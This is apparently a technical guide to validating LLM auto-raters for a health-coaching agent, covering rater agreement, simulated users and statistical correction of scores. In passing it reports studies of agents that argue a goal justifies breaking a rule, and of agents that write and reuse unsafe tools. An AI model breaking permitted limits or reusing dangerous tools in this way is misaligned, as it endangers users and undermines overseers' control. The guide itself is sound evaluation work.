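A team can also use human ratings to learn how to combine turn ratings into a score for the whole conversation. Globerson, Keeling and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills*, did this to rate people's collaboration skills in group chats with AI teammates. Gemini rated each of a person's turns 20 times, and the researchers fitted a regression to predict experts' scores for the whole conversation from those ratings. On conversations left out of the fitting, the regression's agreement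 with the experts was similar to the experts' agreement with each other, which was moderate (kappas from 0.45 to 0.64).

However, their rule for the 20 repeats was strict, and a turn counted as having no evidence of the skill if even one rating was "no evidence". If each independent rating had a 10% chance of that result, the rule would discard 88% of turns. The regression can partly compensate because it is fitted to what remains.

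### What small validations establish

Many studies of agents use an auto-rater written for one purpose and checked on a modest sample. Jiang and Tang studied whether agents break rules when the task would otherwise fail. In one scenario, a traveller urgently needs to reach Tokyo by 9 am, but no train arrives in time and a rule forbids flying. GPT-4o read the agent's written reasoning and scored it from 0 (a principled refusal) to 5 (an argument that the goal justifies breaking the rule).

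To validate these scores, three people scored 300 of the reasoning records. GPT-4o agreed with their majority verdict 92.3% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.817. A sample this size puts the true agreement rate for similar records between about 89% and 95%. But the kappa is oddly low for such high agreement. If the scores had a standard deviation of 1.5, it would imply an average squared error of about 0.8. If all of that error came from the 7.7% of records with disagreements, the typical disagreement would have to be about three grades. So either the scores varied very little, or "agreement" included near misses, or GPT-4o was occasionally very wrong. Reading the 23 or so disagreements would show which explanation is right.

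The validation is good evidence that GPT-4o could apply this rubric to these agents' reasoning. It doesn't cover whether the agents completed their tasks or broke the rules, which the study measured separately. An agent can break a rule without writing a justification, and a score based on its reasoning wouldn't reflect that. A coaching team couldn't cite the 92.3% as evidence that GPT-4o can rate coaching.

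Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, used a much smaller set of 25 cases to study agents that write their own tools. In each case, an agent first did a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive, and could save the code as a tool. It then got a second task where reusing the tool might be dangerous, such as unpacking an archive built to write files outside its folder. Gemini 2.5 Pro read the agent's plan and steps, along with examples of vulnerable code, and judged whether the run was safe. On average across eight models, it judged 65.5% of runs unsafe.

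With 25 cases per model, a single verdict changes a model's rate by 4 points. The lowest rate was 56%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, and the highest was 76%, for GPT-4o. That gap is only five cases, so it could be due to chance, and the auto-rater's errors or self-preference could account for part of it. The overall finding that agents often create or use tools unsafely is much more reliable, because a few wrong verdicts wouldn't change it.

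A human check on so few cases would also be imprecise. If people rechecked the 25 verdicts on one model and about two thirds of the runs were unsafe, a kappa of 0.72 would mean about three disagreements, and the true kappa could be as low as about 0.4. A kappa of 0.82 would mean about two disagreements, and the true kappa could be as low as about 0.6. Checking all 200 runs would narrow these ranges but would still cover only 25 kinds of vulnerability.

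### Simulated users as a second source of error

A simulated user can give away a fact that the coach should have asked for. It can also forget its role or end the conversation early, and the coach may then fail a test that it would have passed with a real person.

These errors can favour one version of the coach. Suppose the simulated user makes a serious mistake on 1% of turns, and each such mistake causes the coach to fail. Two versions would both succeed in 80% of conversations without a mistake, but one takes 5 turns and the other takes 15 because it asks more questions. Their measured success rates are

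0.8 × 0.99⁵ = 76% and 0.8 × 0.99¹⁵ = 69%.

The version that asks more questions looks seven points worse, and running more conversations won't remove the gap.

*MM-ToolSandBox* therefore uses separate verdicts for the agent and the simulated user. To validate them, three experts labelled 100 runs without seeing the auto-rater's verdicts. They had the same information as the auto-rater, so any disagreement came from judgment, not extra knowledge. But if that information omitted something important, the experts and the auto-rater could all be wrong together. The standard for simulated users was also lenient, since they passed even if they were slightly unnatural or ended the conversation because they thought the agent had made an error. A team that wants to exclude unfair tests would need a stricter standard. It should also report how many runs it excludes for each version, since simulated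 users may fail more often in difficult conversations.

Even a simulated user that stays in its role may be too cooperative. When Globerson and colleagues replaced their human participants with Gemini, nearly 100% of conversations contained enough evidence to rate the targeted skill, compared with 92.4% for project management and 85% for conflict resolution with real people. They describe the simulated conversations as "a bit too ideal". They also told simulated participants to behave at a given skill level and found that the auto-rater could identify that level fairly well, but both models worked from the same rubric. Real people don't act out a rubric, so an auto-rater that does well on this test could still misjudge them.

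A simulated user who reports every symptom clearly and answers every question helps find obvious faults in the coach, but real users change the subject, misremember when they went to bed and stop replying. A team can compare simulated and real conversations for length, unanswered questions and early endings, then adjust the simulation where they differ.

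## What the evidence shows in health coaching

Users can report how a coaching conversation felt, but professional coaches and auto-raters have to judge it from the transcript. In *Substance over Style*, Srinivas, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of the same 155 conversations from users, coaches and an auto-rater. On most qualities, the coaches' scores were closer than the auto-rater's to the users' scores. Other studies of health advice and emotional support have found much better agreement on some qualities and worse agreement on others.

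### Three sets of ratings for the same conversations

In the study, 31 people each spent an hour and a half with five coaching agents, in random order. Each person chose a concern from a list, such as sleeping badly under stress or spending too long on the phone, and raised it with every agent.

All five agents ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro. One had a very short prompt and tended to give advice straight away. Two asked many questions before recommending anything. The other two asked fewer questions, made a recommendation sooner and invited feedback on it. In each pair, one agent had basic instructions and the other had instructions based on interviews with 11 professional coaches.

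After each conversation, the user rated 19 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- six on usability, such as whether the agent handled feedback well
- four on working alliance, the sense that coach and client are working together towards agreed changes
- four on motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people explore their reasons for changing
- five on goal setting, such as whether the agent helped to define a specific goal

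Three of the coaches later rated all 155 transcripts on the same statements, and the researchers averaged their scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash also rated each transcript, using a prompt that defined the quality and asked for a score from the user's perspective. The table gives the ICCs, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Questionnaire | Experts and users | Auto-rater and users | Experts and auto-rater |
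|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Working alliance | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Motivational interviewing | 0.25 | 0.26 | −0.09 |
| Goal setting | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

Srinivas and colleagues conclude that auto-raters are a poor substitute for users' opinions, especially on subjective qualities, but may be useful for more objective ones such as goal setting.

### How much of the gap is real

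The comparison favours the experts because it sets an average of three people against one auto-rater. Averaging removes some of each expert's individual error. If the experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.4, say, the average of three would correlate with users' scores more strongly than a single expert's would, by a factor of

√(3 / (1 + 2 × 0.4)) ≈ 1.29.

If we treat the ICCs as correlations, which is only roughly right, a single expert would then get about 0.40 on usability, 0.37 on both working alliance and goal setting, and 0.19 on motivational interviewing. That expert would still be well ahead of the auto-rater on usability and working alliance, but not on goal setting or motivational interviewing.

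One of the six usability statements, "The agent failed to recognize a lot of my inputs", probably lowers the auto-rater's ICC because its negative wording conflicts with the auto-rater's prompt. Users who liked the agent would give this statement a low score, but the prompt reserves a 5 for conversations that meet the criteria perfectly, so Gemini may have given good conversations a high score. On this statement, the auto-rater's ICC was −0.39 with users and −0.50 with experts, which is hard to explain by ordinary error. Averaged over all six statements, the ICC with users was 0.39 for experts and 0.14 for the auto-rater. Without this statement, the experts' lead is smaller, at 0.43 to 0.25.

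The sample is also too small to support fine distinctions. With 155 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the auto-rater's ICC runs from about 0.27 to 0.53 on goal setting and from about 0.11 to 0.40 on motivational interviewing. The true intervals are wider because each user contributed five conversations. So the study doesn't firmly establish that the auto-rater judges goal setting better than motivational interviewing, though that is plausible.

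The study was also limited to one auto-rater and one prompt, which contained no rated examples. Such examples helped the same model a great deal in the role-play study, so better prompting might have helped here too.

However, users' ratings also depend on how generous each user is, which nobody can tell from a transcript. A strict user might give all five agents 2s and 3s for conversations that another user would rate 4. This lowers both experts' and auto-raters' agreement with users. It matters less to a team that only wants to know which agent is better, because the team can subtract each user's average score before comparing the agents.

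The motivational interviewing results are the most surprising. Experts matched users no better than the auto-rater did, even though this is a professional coaching skill. The experts and the auto-rater also disagreed with each other, so they may have picked up on different parts of what users felt. If so, averaging their standardised scores would give a correlation with users of about

(0.25 + 0.26) / √(2 × (1 − 0.09)) ≈ 0.38,

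which is higher than for either alone but still low. It seems that reading a transcript is a poor way to find out whether someone felt motivated, whoever does the reading.

### What satisfied the users

Users also rated their overall satisfaction with each conversation, and the researchers used a regression to find which statements predicted it. The first column of numbers below gives the change in satisfaction for each extra point on a statement, holding the others constant. The last two columns give the ICCs for that statement.

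| Statement, shortened | Change in satisfaction | Experts and users | Auto-rater and users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic and engaging personality | +0.22 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Handled my feedback well | +0.21 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Made me confident that I can change | +0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Helped me understand and frame my goals | +0.15 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Failed to recognise my inputs | −0.11 | 0.22 | −0.39 |
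| Helped me explore my motivation | −0.15 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Helped me define a specific goal | +0.06 (not significant) | 0.41 | 0.39 |

The auto-rater agreed with users about as well on feedback as on any other topic, and feedback clearly mattered to them. It did equally well on whether the agent had helped define a specific goal, but neither that nor the other goal-setting statements in the regression had much effect on satisfaction. A team that kept only the auto-rater's goal-setting scores, because they agreed best with users, would therefore learn little about user satisfaction. Specific goals might still help people change their habits, but the study didn't measure that.

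The auto-rater did badly at judging whether the conversation had helped the user understand and frame their goals. A transcript often doesn't show whether the user came away with a clearer idea of what they wanted, though it does show whether the agent adjusted its advice after an objection.

Users and experts can also want different things from a coach. The agent that combined the coaches' instructions with many questions explored motivation at length, as the coaches had advised. Only 3% of users ranked it among their two favourites, and users said they had to force 71% of their conversations with it to end. The agent with the same instructions but fewer questions and earlier recommendations was the most popular, and 42% of users ranked it first. Users had to force less than a fifth of their conversations with it to end.

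A checklist based on the coaches' advice might not distinguish between these two agents. Both could get full marks for asking why the user wants to change, in which case an auto-rater would miss what annoyed people even if it applied the checklist correctly. Adding a criterion such as "asks no more questions than it needs" might help, though the right number of questions depends on the user. A team could also record how often users break off a conversation, which requires no rater.

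### Where agreement is higher

*The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025), another Google study, reports much better agreement on a different task. It describes a system with separate agents for data analysis, health knowledge and coaching. To answer a question such as "Has my running gotten faster since last month?", the data-analysis agent first plans a statistical analysis. An auto-rater and human data scientists evaluated these plans. The auto-rater agreed with the data scientists 82.4% of the time, and the data scientists agreed with each other 82.2% of the time. The ICC was 0.838.

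Analysis plans are easier to rate for several reasons. Each plan is a single document, and most of what a rater needs is in it, the question and a description of the data. For the sleep coach, a rater could check whether a plan compares the right months and says what to do about nights when the user didn't wear the tracker, and neither check depends on how the user felt. Data scientists also share training in what makes a plan sound, and a rubric with many narrow items makes agreement more likely, as it did with the Precise Boolean rubrics.

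The figures also depend on a change to the rubric, because Heydari and colleagues removed 7 of its 33 items. Suppose the auto-rater and the experts had agreed on those seven only 50% of the time. Putting the items back would lower overall agreement to

(26 × 82.4% + 7 × 50%) / 33 ≈ 75.5%.

The implications depend on how well the experts agreed with each other on the seven items. If they also agreed only 50% of the time, their overall agreement would fall to about 75.4%, and the auto-rater would still be as good as an expert. In that case, the items were probably too vague, and removing them improved the rubric. If the experts agreed on those items as often as on the rest, their overall agreement would stay at about 82%, and removing the items would have hidden a weakness in the auto-rater.

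A team that removes items to improve agreement should measure the result on new plans, just as it should after rewording a prompt. If a removed item covered something important, such as how to handle missing data, a person still has to check it.

Heydari and colleagues ran ten evaluations of their system and its parts. They used automated scoring for data analysis, medical knowledge and diagnosis, but used only end-users or professional coaches for the four evaluations that involved coaching conversations. Those four took 908 of the project's 1,120 hours of human rating.

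The 82.4% agreement is close to the median agreement of 0.83 in the healthcare review by Li and colleagues, which also reported medians of 0.78 for kappa and 0.69 for correlation. The auto-rater's ICCs with coaching users, from 0.16 to 0.41, look very poor by comparison, even allowing for the difference between an ICC and a correlation.

But the medians are weak evidence about coaching. Each comes from only 10 to 13 of the review's 134 studies, and researchers may be more willing to report agreement when it is good. The review covers many kinds of task, including diagnosis and summarising clinical notes, with 18 studies in mental and behavioural health and 17 in patient education and communication. Li and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "LLM-as-a-Judge", so they would have missed *Substance over Style* and the Personal Health Agent paper, whose abstracts contain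 no such phrase.

Newer models can do well at judging some personal health advice. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (Kim, Lee and Cheon, 2026) compared two versions of a Korean company's system for explaining health-check results. Two members of staff each chose the better answer to 120 questions, and four auto-raters scored the same answers. Claude Opus 5.5 preferred the same answer as each person in 90.0% of cases, almost as often as the two people agreed with each other (91.7%). Agreement with each person was 84–89% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 78–80% for GPT-6 Sol and 73–75% for Solar Pro 4.

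The staff preferred the new version about two thirds of the time, so an auto-rater that always chose it would match them in 67–68% of cases. Solar Pro 4 agreed with them only slightly more often. The new version's answers were also about a third longer on average, and part of the agreement could come from a shared preference for longer answers. The two staff members had no clinical training and worked for the company that built the system.

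Opus and Gemini agreed closely on whether the numbers in an answer were accurate (kappa 0.83) but much less on whether it was useful (0.46) or medically safe (0.47). The kappa for safety is low partly because most answers got the same score, and the two models gave identical safety scores 90% of the time. They gave the same usefulness score only 69% of the time. The choice of auto-rater therefore makes more difference for usefulness than for numerical accuracy. Such disagreement means that at least one model is often wrong or the criterion is vague.

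### Empathy scores

A coach also has to respond well to people who are upset. Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* with MentalAlign-70k, a dataset of 1,000 requests for mental health support, each with one human reply and nine from language models. Three people with psychiatric training and four auto-raters scored the replies from 1 to 5 on seven qualities.

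The auto-raters gave inflated scores for most qualities. The inflation was largest for empathy, which they scored 0.58 to 0.82 points higher than the experts did. GPT-4o gave empathy an average score of 4.78, compared with 3.96 from the experts.

Subtracting a constant from GPT-4o's scores wouldn't fully correct their inflation. The experts gave LLaMA-3.1-8B's replies an average of 4.36 out of 5 for empathy, so GPT-4o could have inflated that average by at most 0.64. Its average inflation was 0.82, so it must have inflated the scores of some weaker models by more. This narrows the gap between models, so a real improvement in a coach's empathy could look smaller than it is.

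Badawi and colleagues found much better agreement on how the models ranked. The consistency ICC, which ignores constant differences between raters, ranged from 0.85 to 0.95 on guidance and informativeness. On empathy it ranged from 0.84 to 0.91, but these estimates were much less certain. For example, GPT-4o's 95% confidence interval for empathy ran from 0.33 to 0.89. On safety, the ICCs were only 0.26 to 0.69, partly because the models' safety scores differed so little. The experts' average safety scores for the nine models all fell between 4.46 and 4.96, whereas their guidance scores ranged from 3.07 to 4.51.

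These ICCs compare average scores for whole systems, so they don't show that an auto-rater can judge a single reply. The study's squared errors give some idea of how well it can. For guidance, o4-mini had the highest ICC, 0.948, with an average squared error of 1.11 and an average inflation of 0.44. Removing the inflation leaves a typical error of

√(1.11 − 0.44²) ≈ 0.96 points.

Some of this error comes from the human ratings, but an error of almost one point on a five-point scale is too large for picking out individual replies that gave bad guidance.

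### Agreement that users don't notice

Users are the best judges of whether a reply felt supportive, but they can miss problems in a supportive reply. Suppose a user tells the sleep coach that her partner snores, won't see a doctor and obviously doesn't care whether she sleeps. The coach could comfort her with "That sounds exhausting", or suggest that her partner may be afraid of what a doctor would find. It could also write "You're right, he's being selfish", which endorses her view of someone it has almost no information about.

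*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) measured these three behaviours, which it calls Soothe, Reframe and Endorse, in about 9,000 replies by GPT-5.6 to Reddit posts. Telling the model to act as a close friend increased endorsement and reduced reframing, while telling it to act as a therapist did the opposite. Yet members of the public rated the two kinds of reply almost equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4.

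Lay raters often missed endorsement even when the rubric included a direct question about it. Two clinically trained raters both marked endorsement as present in 30 cases, but a majority of the lay raters noticed it in only 18. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The lay raters were paid to read strangers' posts. A user who had just complained about her own partner might be even less likely to object when the coach agreed with her, but the study didn't test this.

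The auto-raters did better on the 60 replies that both experts had rated. The table gives weighted kappas.

| Raters | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert and the other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and the experts' average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max and the experts' average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Lay average and the experts' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

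Chi and colleagues point out that an average of two experts is easier to agree with than a single expert, so these results do not show that the auto-raters are better than the experts at recognising endorsement. If two experts correlate at 0.40, even a perfect measure of what their ratings have in common would correlate with their average at only about 0.76. The auto-raters' correlations of 0.63 and 0.65 are fairly close to that limit.

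The kappas are probably higher than they would be in normal use, because the researchers deliberately included replies that Qwen had given high and low endorsement scores. This might have favoured Qwen, though Claude did equally well. The experts' agreement with each other is a bigger problem, at only 0.40 with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. Endorsement is sometimes appropriate, for example when someone has treated the user badly. A coaching team would need a clear rule about when it goes too far before it could trust scores from experts or models.

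### Missing information

A user who doesn't know that snoring and daytime sleepiness can be signs of sleep apnoea won't notice when the coach fails to mention it. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether auto-raters detect such omissions. It used 1,281 single-question conversations from HealthBench and 540 replies to questions about pregnancy and young adults' mental health, for which clinicians had listed what was missing and how much harm it could do.

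The researchers measured performance by AUC, roughly the chance that an auto-rater scores a random complete reply above a random incomplete one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5 Mini and a medical model called OpenBioLLM scored between 0.49 and 0.56 on the first set and between 0.50 and 0.66 on HealthBench. To catch 90% of the incomplete replies, clinicians would still have had to read 90–92% of all replies, about as many as if they had picked replies at random.

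Some prompts raised F1 without making the rater better at telling which replies were incomplete. Giving Llama worked examples raised its F1 on HealthBench from 0.42 to 0.75, while its AUC went from 0.65 to 0.64. The examples had made it call more replies incomplete. Because 77% of the replies were incomplete, a program that flagged every reply would have had an F1 of 0.87.

Even when an auto-rater and a clinician both rated a reply incomplete, they often gave different reasons. Their reasons fully matched in 24.6% of these cases, partly matched in 45.2% and had nothing in common in 30.2%. For a reply about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician said it should warn about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the auto-rater's explanation listed missing warnings about conditions such as pre-eclampsia. A developer who revised the reply using that explanation would have left out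 the clinician's warning. GPT-5 Mini classified the reasons, including its own, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

DeLucia and colleagues also tried giving the auto-raters a checklist for each question. On HealthBench, where physicians had written the checklists, AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. On the other set, where a model had written them, AUC was 0.50 or 0.51. The researchers exclude the HealthBench result from their main findings because it is circular. GPT-4.1 had produced the reference labels by applying the same checklists, so the high AUCs only show that other models apply them much as GPT-4.1 does. Still, the contrast suggests that auto-raters are much better at checking for specified information than at working out which information a patient needs.

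The study has other limits. None of its three auto-raters is among today's strongest models. It also tested single replies, whereas a coach can supply missing information later in a conversation. Its HealthBench labels are less direct than the clinicians' own lists of omissions, but the auto-raters did worse where the labels were more direct, so better labels would probably not have changed the conclusion.

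### Who should rate which quality

For the sleep coach, the evidence supports a division like this:

| Quality | Who should rate it |
|---|---|
| Figures, dates and calculations are correct | Auto-rater, with access to the tracker data |
| The coach responds to feedback and suggests a specific next step | Auto-rater, with regular checks against users' ratings |
| The user feels understood, motivated and confident | Users |
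| The plan is realistic for this user | Users |
| The coach endorses a doubtful or harmful view | Clinicians, with an auto-rater to find likely cases |
| Necessary warnings and questions are present | Auto-rater, using criteria written by clinicians |
| The advice is medically safe | Clinicians |

Users should judge whether a plan is realistic, because the relevant facts may never appear in the conversation. In *Substance over Style*, the auto-rater's ICC with users on whether the goal was realistic and attainable was only 0.19, and the experts' ICC with users was 0.37. A user may know that she won't follow a plan but be too polite to tell the coach. The team can ask her directly, with a question such as "Do you expect to do this tonight?", after the conversation ends.

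An auto-rater can still help with the qualities that clinicians judge. It can search thousands of conversations for replies that take the user's side in a dispute, and clinicians can decide which ones went too far. For warnings, clinicians could write a criterion that requires the coach to recommend seeing a doctor whenever a user mentions both loud snoring and falling asleep during the day, and the auto-rater can then apply it to every conversation. Clinicians would also need to read some conversations without the checklist to find problems it doesn't cover.

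## Correcting scores with a small human sample

Clinicians and users can't rate every conversation, even where they are the best judges. But people can rate a few hundred replies that the auto-rater has also scored, and the team can use the differences between the two sets of scores to correct the auto-rater's results on thousands more. This corrects an average or a percentage but not the score of any single reply. It also saves fewer human ratings than one might hope.

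### Drawing the calibration sample

A *calibration sample* is a random sample of outputs that both people and the auto-rater have rated. For the sleep coach, a program could pick 200 of the month's replies at random, and people would rate them without seeing the auto-rater's verdicts. Replies that users complained about can't replace a random sample, because the auto-rater may make different errors on them. The same is true of replies that the team used to refine the auto-rater's prompt, because it probably makes unusually few errors on those. The sample also stops being random if the human raters skip the hard cases.

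A random sample contains few unsafe replies, so a team may want to oversample risky ones. That works if the team knows each reply's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. Suppose the auto-rater flags 400 of 5,000 replies as unsafe, and people read 100 from each group:

| Auto-rater's verdict | Replies | Read by people | Unsafe among those read | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 100 | 50 | 4 |
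| Not flagged | 4,600 | 100 | 7 | 46 |

Each unflagged reply in the sample represents 46 replies, and each flagged one represents 4. The estimated number of unsafe replies is therefore 50 × 4 + 7 × 46 = 522, or 10.4% of the total. Without these weights, the team would conclude that 28.5% of replies are unsafe (57 of 200) and that the auto-rater catches 88% of them (50 of 57). The weighted estimate of the catch rate is only 38% (200 of 522).

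Oversampling flagged replies gives the team more failures to study, but it doesn't improve the overall estimate. The standard error here is 2.4 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for a simple random sample of 200, because most of the uncertainty is about how many unsafe replies the auto-rater missed. Oversampling by some other sign of risk, such as a user mentioning a symptom, might work better.

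In their study of German clinical questions, Philipp and colleagues oversampled questions for which none of the five models had reproduced the reference answer word for word, expecting more wrong answers among them. These made up four fifths of the 3,800 questions in the sample. The models' accuracies, from 17.8% to 66.0%, therefore describe this harder mix. Estimating accuracy on the full pool of 26,598 questions would require reweighting the results.

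### Correcting a percentage

An auto-rater's *sensitivity* is the share of unsafe replies that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of safe replies that it leaves alone. It flags some replies correctly and others by mistake:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

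Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to auto-raters in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

In the earlier sample of 200 replies, the auto-rater flagged 8 of the 20 unsafe replies and 8 of the 180 safe ones, so its sensitivity was 0.40 and its specificity 0.956. Suppose it flags 12% of 5,000 replies the following month, up from 8% in the sample. The corrected rate is

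(0.12 + 0.956 − 1) / (0.40 + 0.956 − 1) ≈ 21%.

Because the denominator is 0.356, each extra percentage point in the flagged rate adds about 2.8 points (1/0.356) to the corrected rate. The share of unsafe replies has roughly doubled from 10%, but the flagged rate has risen by only four points. With these error rates, the flagged rate is too low when more than about 7% of replies are unsafe and too high when fewer are.

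The 21% estimate is very uncertain because the sensitivity comes from only 20 unsafe replies. An exact 95% interval for the sensitivity runs from about 0.19 to 0.64, slightly wider than the approximate interval given earlier. Putting those values into the formula gives true rates of about 52% and 13%.

Lee and colleagues use an interval that includes all three sources of error. If *r* is the corrected rate, then

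variance of *r* = [variance of flagged rate + (1 − *r*)² × variance of specificity + *r*² × variance of sensitivity] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)².

Each variance on the right is *p*(1 − *p*) divided by the number of replies used to estimate that proportion. With some adjustments for small samples, this gives a 95% interval from about 8% to 35%. The upper end may be too low, because the method treats the correction as linear, but the corrected rate rises at an increasing rate as sensitivity falls. About three quarters of the variance comes from the 20 unsafe replies and only 3% from the 5,000 auto-ratings, so auto-rating more replies would barely narrow the interval.

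The team could get a more precise estimate by changing the mix of safe and unsafe replies that people rate, as Lee and colleagues recommend. With 200 human ratings, the best mix here would be about 78 unsafe replies and 122 safe ones, which would cut the standard error by about a quarter. However, people would have to read hundreds of random replies to find 78 unsafe ones. Writing unsafe replies would be quicker, but the auto-rater might catch them more easily than real ones.

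Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4.1 mini as the auto-rater and a tenth of the votes as the calibration sample. The correction removed most of the bias from the win rates of six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95–99% of the time. But the intervals averaged 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to tell apart two versions of the same coach.

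### Correcting an average score

The standard method for a numerical score is *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It adds the average gap between human and auto-rater scores to the auto-rater's average:

estimate = auto-rater's average on all other conversations + (human average − auto-rater's average in the calibration sample).

Suppose the auto-rater gives 5,000 coaching conversations an average score of 4.2. In a calibration sample of 200 other conversations, its average is 4.3 and the human average is 3.8. The auto-rater scores half a point too high on average, so the corrected estimate for the 5,000 conversations is 4.2 + (3.8 − 4.3) = 3.7.

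The precision depends mainly on how much the gap varies from one conversation to the next. If the standard deviation is 0.8 for the auto-rater's scores, 1.0 for the human scores and 0.9 for the gap, then

standard error = √(0.8²/5,000 + 0.9²/200) ≈ 0.065.

The 200 human ratings alone would give an average of 3.8 with a standard error of 1.0/√200, or 0.071. Adding the 5,000 auto-ratings reduces the standard error by less than a tenth, and even an unlimited number would reduce it only to 0.064.

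If the gap varied more than the human scores do, this estimate would be worse than ignoring the auto-rater. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, describe an established remedy, which is to take a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the plain human average. The best weight for the corrected estimate is

covariance of human and auto-rater scores / [(1 + *n*/*N*) × variance of auto-rater scores],

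where *n* is the number of conversations in the calibration sample and *N* the number of others. The standard deviations above imply a covariance of 0.415, so the weight is 0.415 / (1.04 × 0.64) ≈ 0.62. The estimate becomes 3.74 and the standard error 0.061, which is what about 270 human ratings would achieve on their own. When an auto-rater's scores are unrelated to people's, its weight is zero and the human average stands.

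Prediction-powered inference also works for percentages, but it can give a very different answer from Rogan–Gladen. In the safety example, people called 10% of the calibration sample unsafe and the auto-rater flagged 8%. The unweighted version of prediction-powered inference therefore adds two points to the new flagged rate of 12% and gives 14%, while Rogan–Gladen gives 21%.

Which correction to believe depends on where the sample came from. If it came from an earlier month and unsafe replies have since become more common, the two-point gap is out of date, because an auto-rater that misses 60% of unsafe replies undercounts them by more as they become more common. Rogan–Gladen accounts for this change, as long as the auto-rater's sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same. Lee and colleagues confirmed this difference between the methods in simulations, where prediction-powered inference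 was biased whenever the true rate in the calibration sample differed from the rate they wanted to estimate.

If the sample is a random selection from the same month, Rogan–Gladen and prediction-powered inference are both close to right on average, and the weighted version of prediction-powered inference is normally more precise. A fresh sample is safer than an old one because the new unsafe replies may be of a kind that the auto-rater catches less often, or a provider may have updated the auto-rater's model. With an old sample, either change would bias the Rogan–Gladen estimate too.

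### How many human ratings an auto-rater can save

Dorner and colleagues asked how much any such method could save. They measure the saving as a factor. If the auto-rater makes 200 human ratings as informative as 300, the factor is 1.5. For yes/no scores, they prove that no unbiased method can exceed

1 / (1 − *ρ*²),

where *ρ* is the correlation between the human and auto-rater verdicts. The weighted version of prediction-powered inference reaches this limit when the number of auto-ratings is unlimited. The proof covers methods that see only the two sets of verdicts and have no separate model of how they depend on the question.

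Their main theorem is that if an auto-rater agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task, then *ρ*² is at most 0.5. The factor is then at most 2, however many auto-ratings the team collects.

The safety example just meets this condition, because 90% of the coach's replies were safe and the auto-rater agreed with people on 90%. Its *ρ*² is only 0.15, so the factor is 1.18 and the 200 human ratings are worth at most about 237. If all the auto-rater's errors had been false alarms, agreement would still have been 90%, but the factor would have been 1.8. As a coach improves, a factor above 2 requires higher agreement. Once 99% of replies are safe, the auto-rater has to agree with people more than 99% of the time.

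High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. An auto-rater with 90% agreement can score one model up to 10 points too high and another up to 10 points too low, so in the worst case it can reverse the order of two models almost 20 points apart. Dorner and colleagues ranked ten leading models on the MMLU exam questions, using answers from Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, as the answer key. The resulting ranking differed greatly from the true one.

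They also calculated the best possible factor for several pairs of auto-raters and models on MMLU and MT-bench. It stayed below 2, often far below on MMLU, except when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting Llama 3.1 405B give probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts raised the factor, but it still stayed below 2 when that auto-rater judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer auto-raters are more accurate, but so are the models they judge, and the theorem depends only on how their accuracy compares.

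The limit doesn't apply where judging is much easier than doing the task. Checking the sleep coach's figures against the tracker data is easier than writing a good coaching reply, so an auto-rater with the data might make far fewer errors than the coach. If it made a quarter as many, the limit would rise from 2 to 8. The auto-rater probably has no such advantage when it has to notice a missing warning. The team could also divide conversations into groups and correct each group separately, though in the paper's experiments this rarely saved more than half the human ratings that grouping alone would need.

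Lee and colleagues compared the Rogan–Gladen correction with estimating the rate directly from the same number of human ratings. The most favourable case for the correction is when half the outputs are good. Even then, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 0.85 for the correction to be more precise. If 90% of outputs are good, both must be at least 0.93. None of the seven auto-raters tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. A team with a fresh random sample should therefore calculate the plain human average first, then check whether a correction narrows its interval.

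### Comparing two versions

Calibrating the auto-rater on one version of the coach and reusing the result for the next can make the comparison between them less accurate. Suppose both versions give unsafe advice in 10% of replies, but version 2 words it more carefully, so the auto-rater's sensitivity falls from 0.40 to 0.20. The auto-rater flags 8% of version 1's replies and 6% of version 2's. Correcting both with version 1's error rates gives 10% and 4.4%, which widens the false gap from 2 percentage points to 5.6.

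*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found errors of this kind on exam questions from MMLU-Pro. The table shows Gemma 3 12B's lead over Qwen 2.5 7B in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the auto-rater.

| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw auto-rater verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 |
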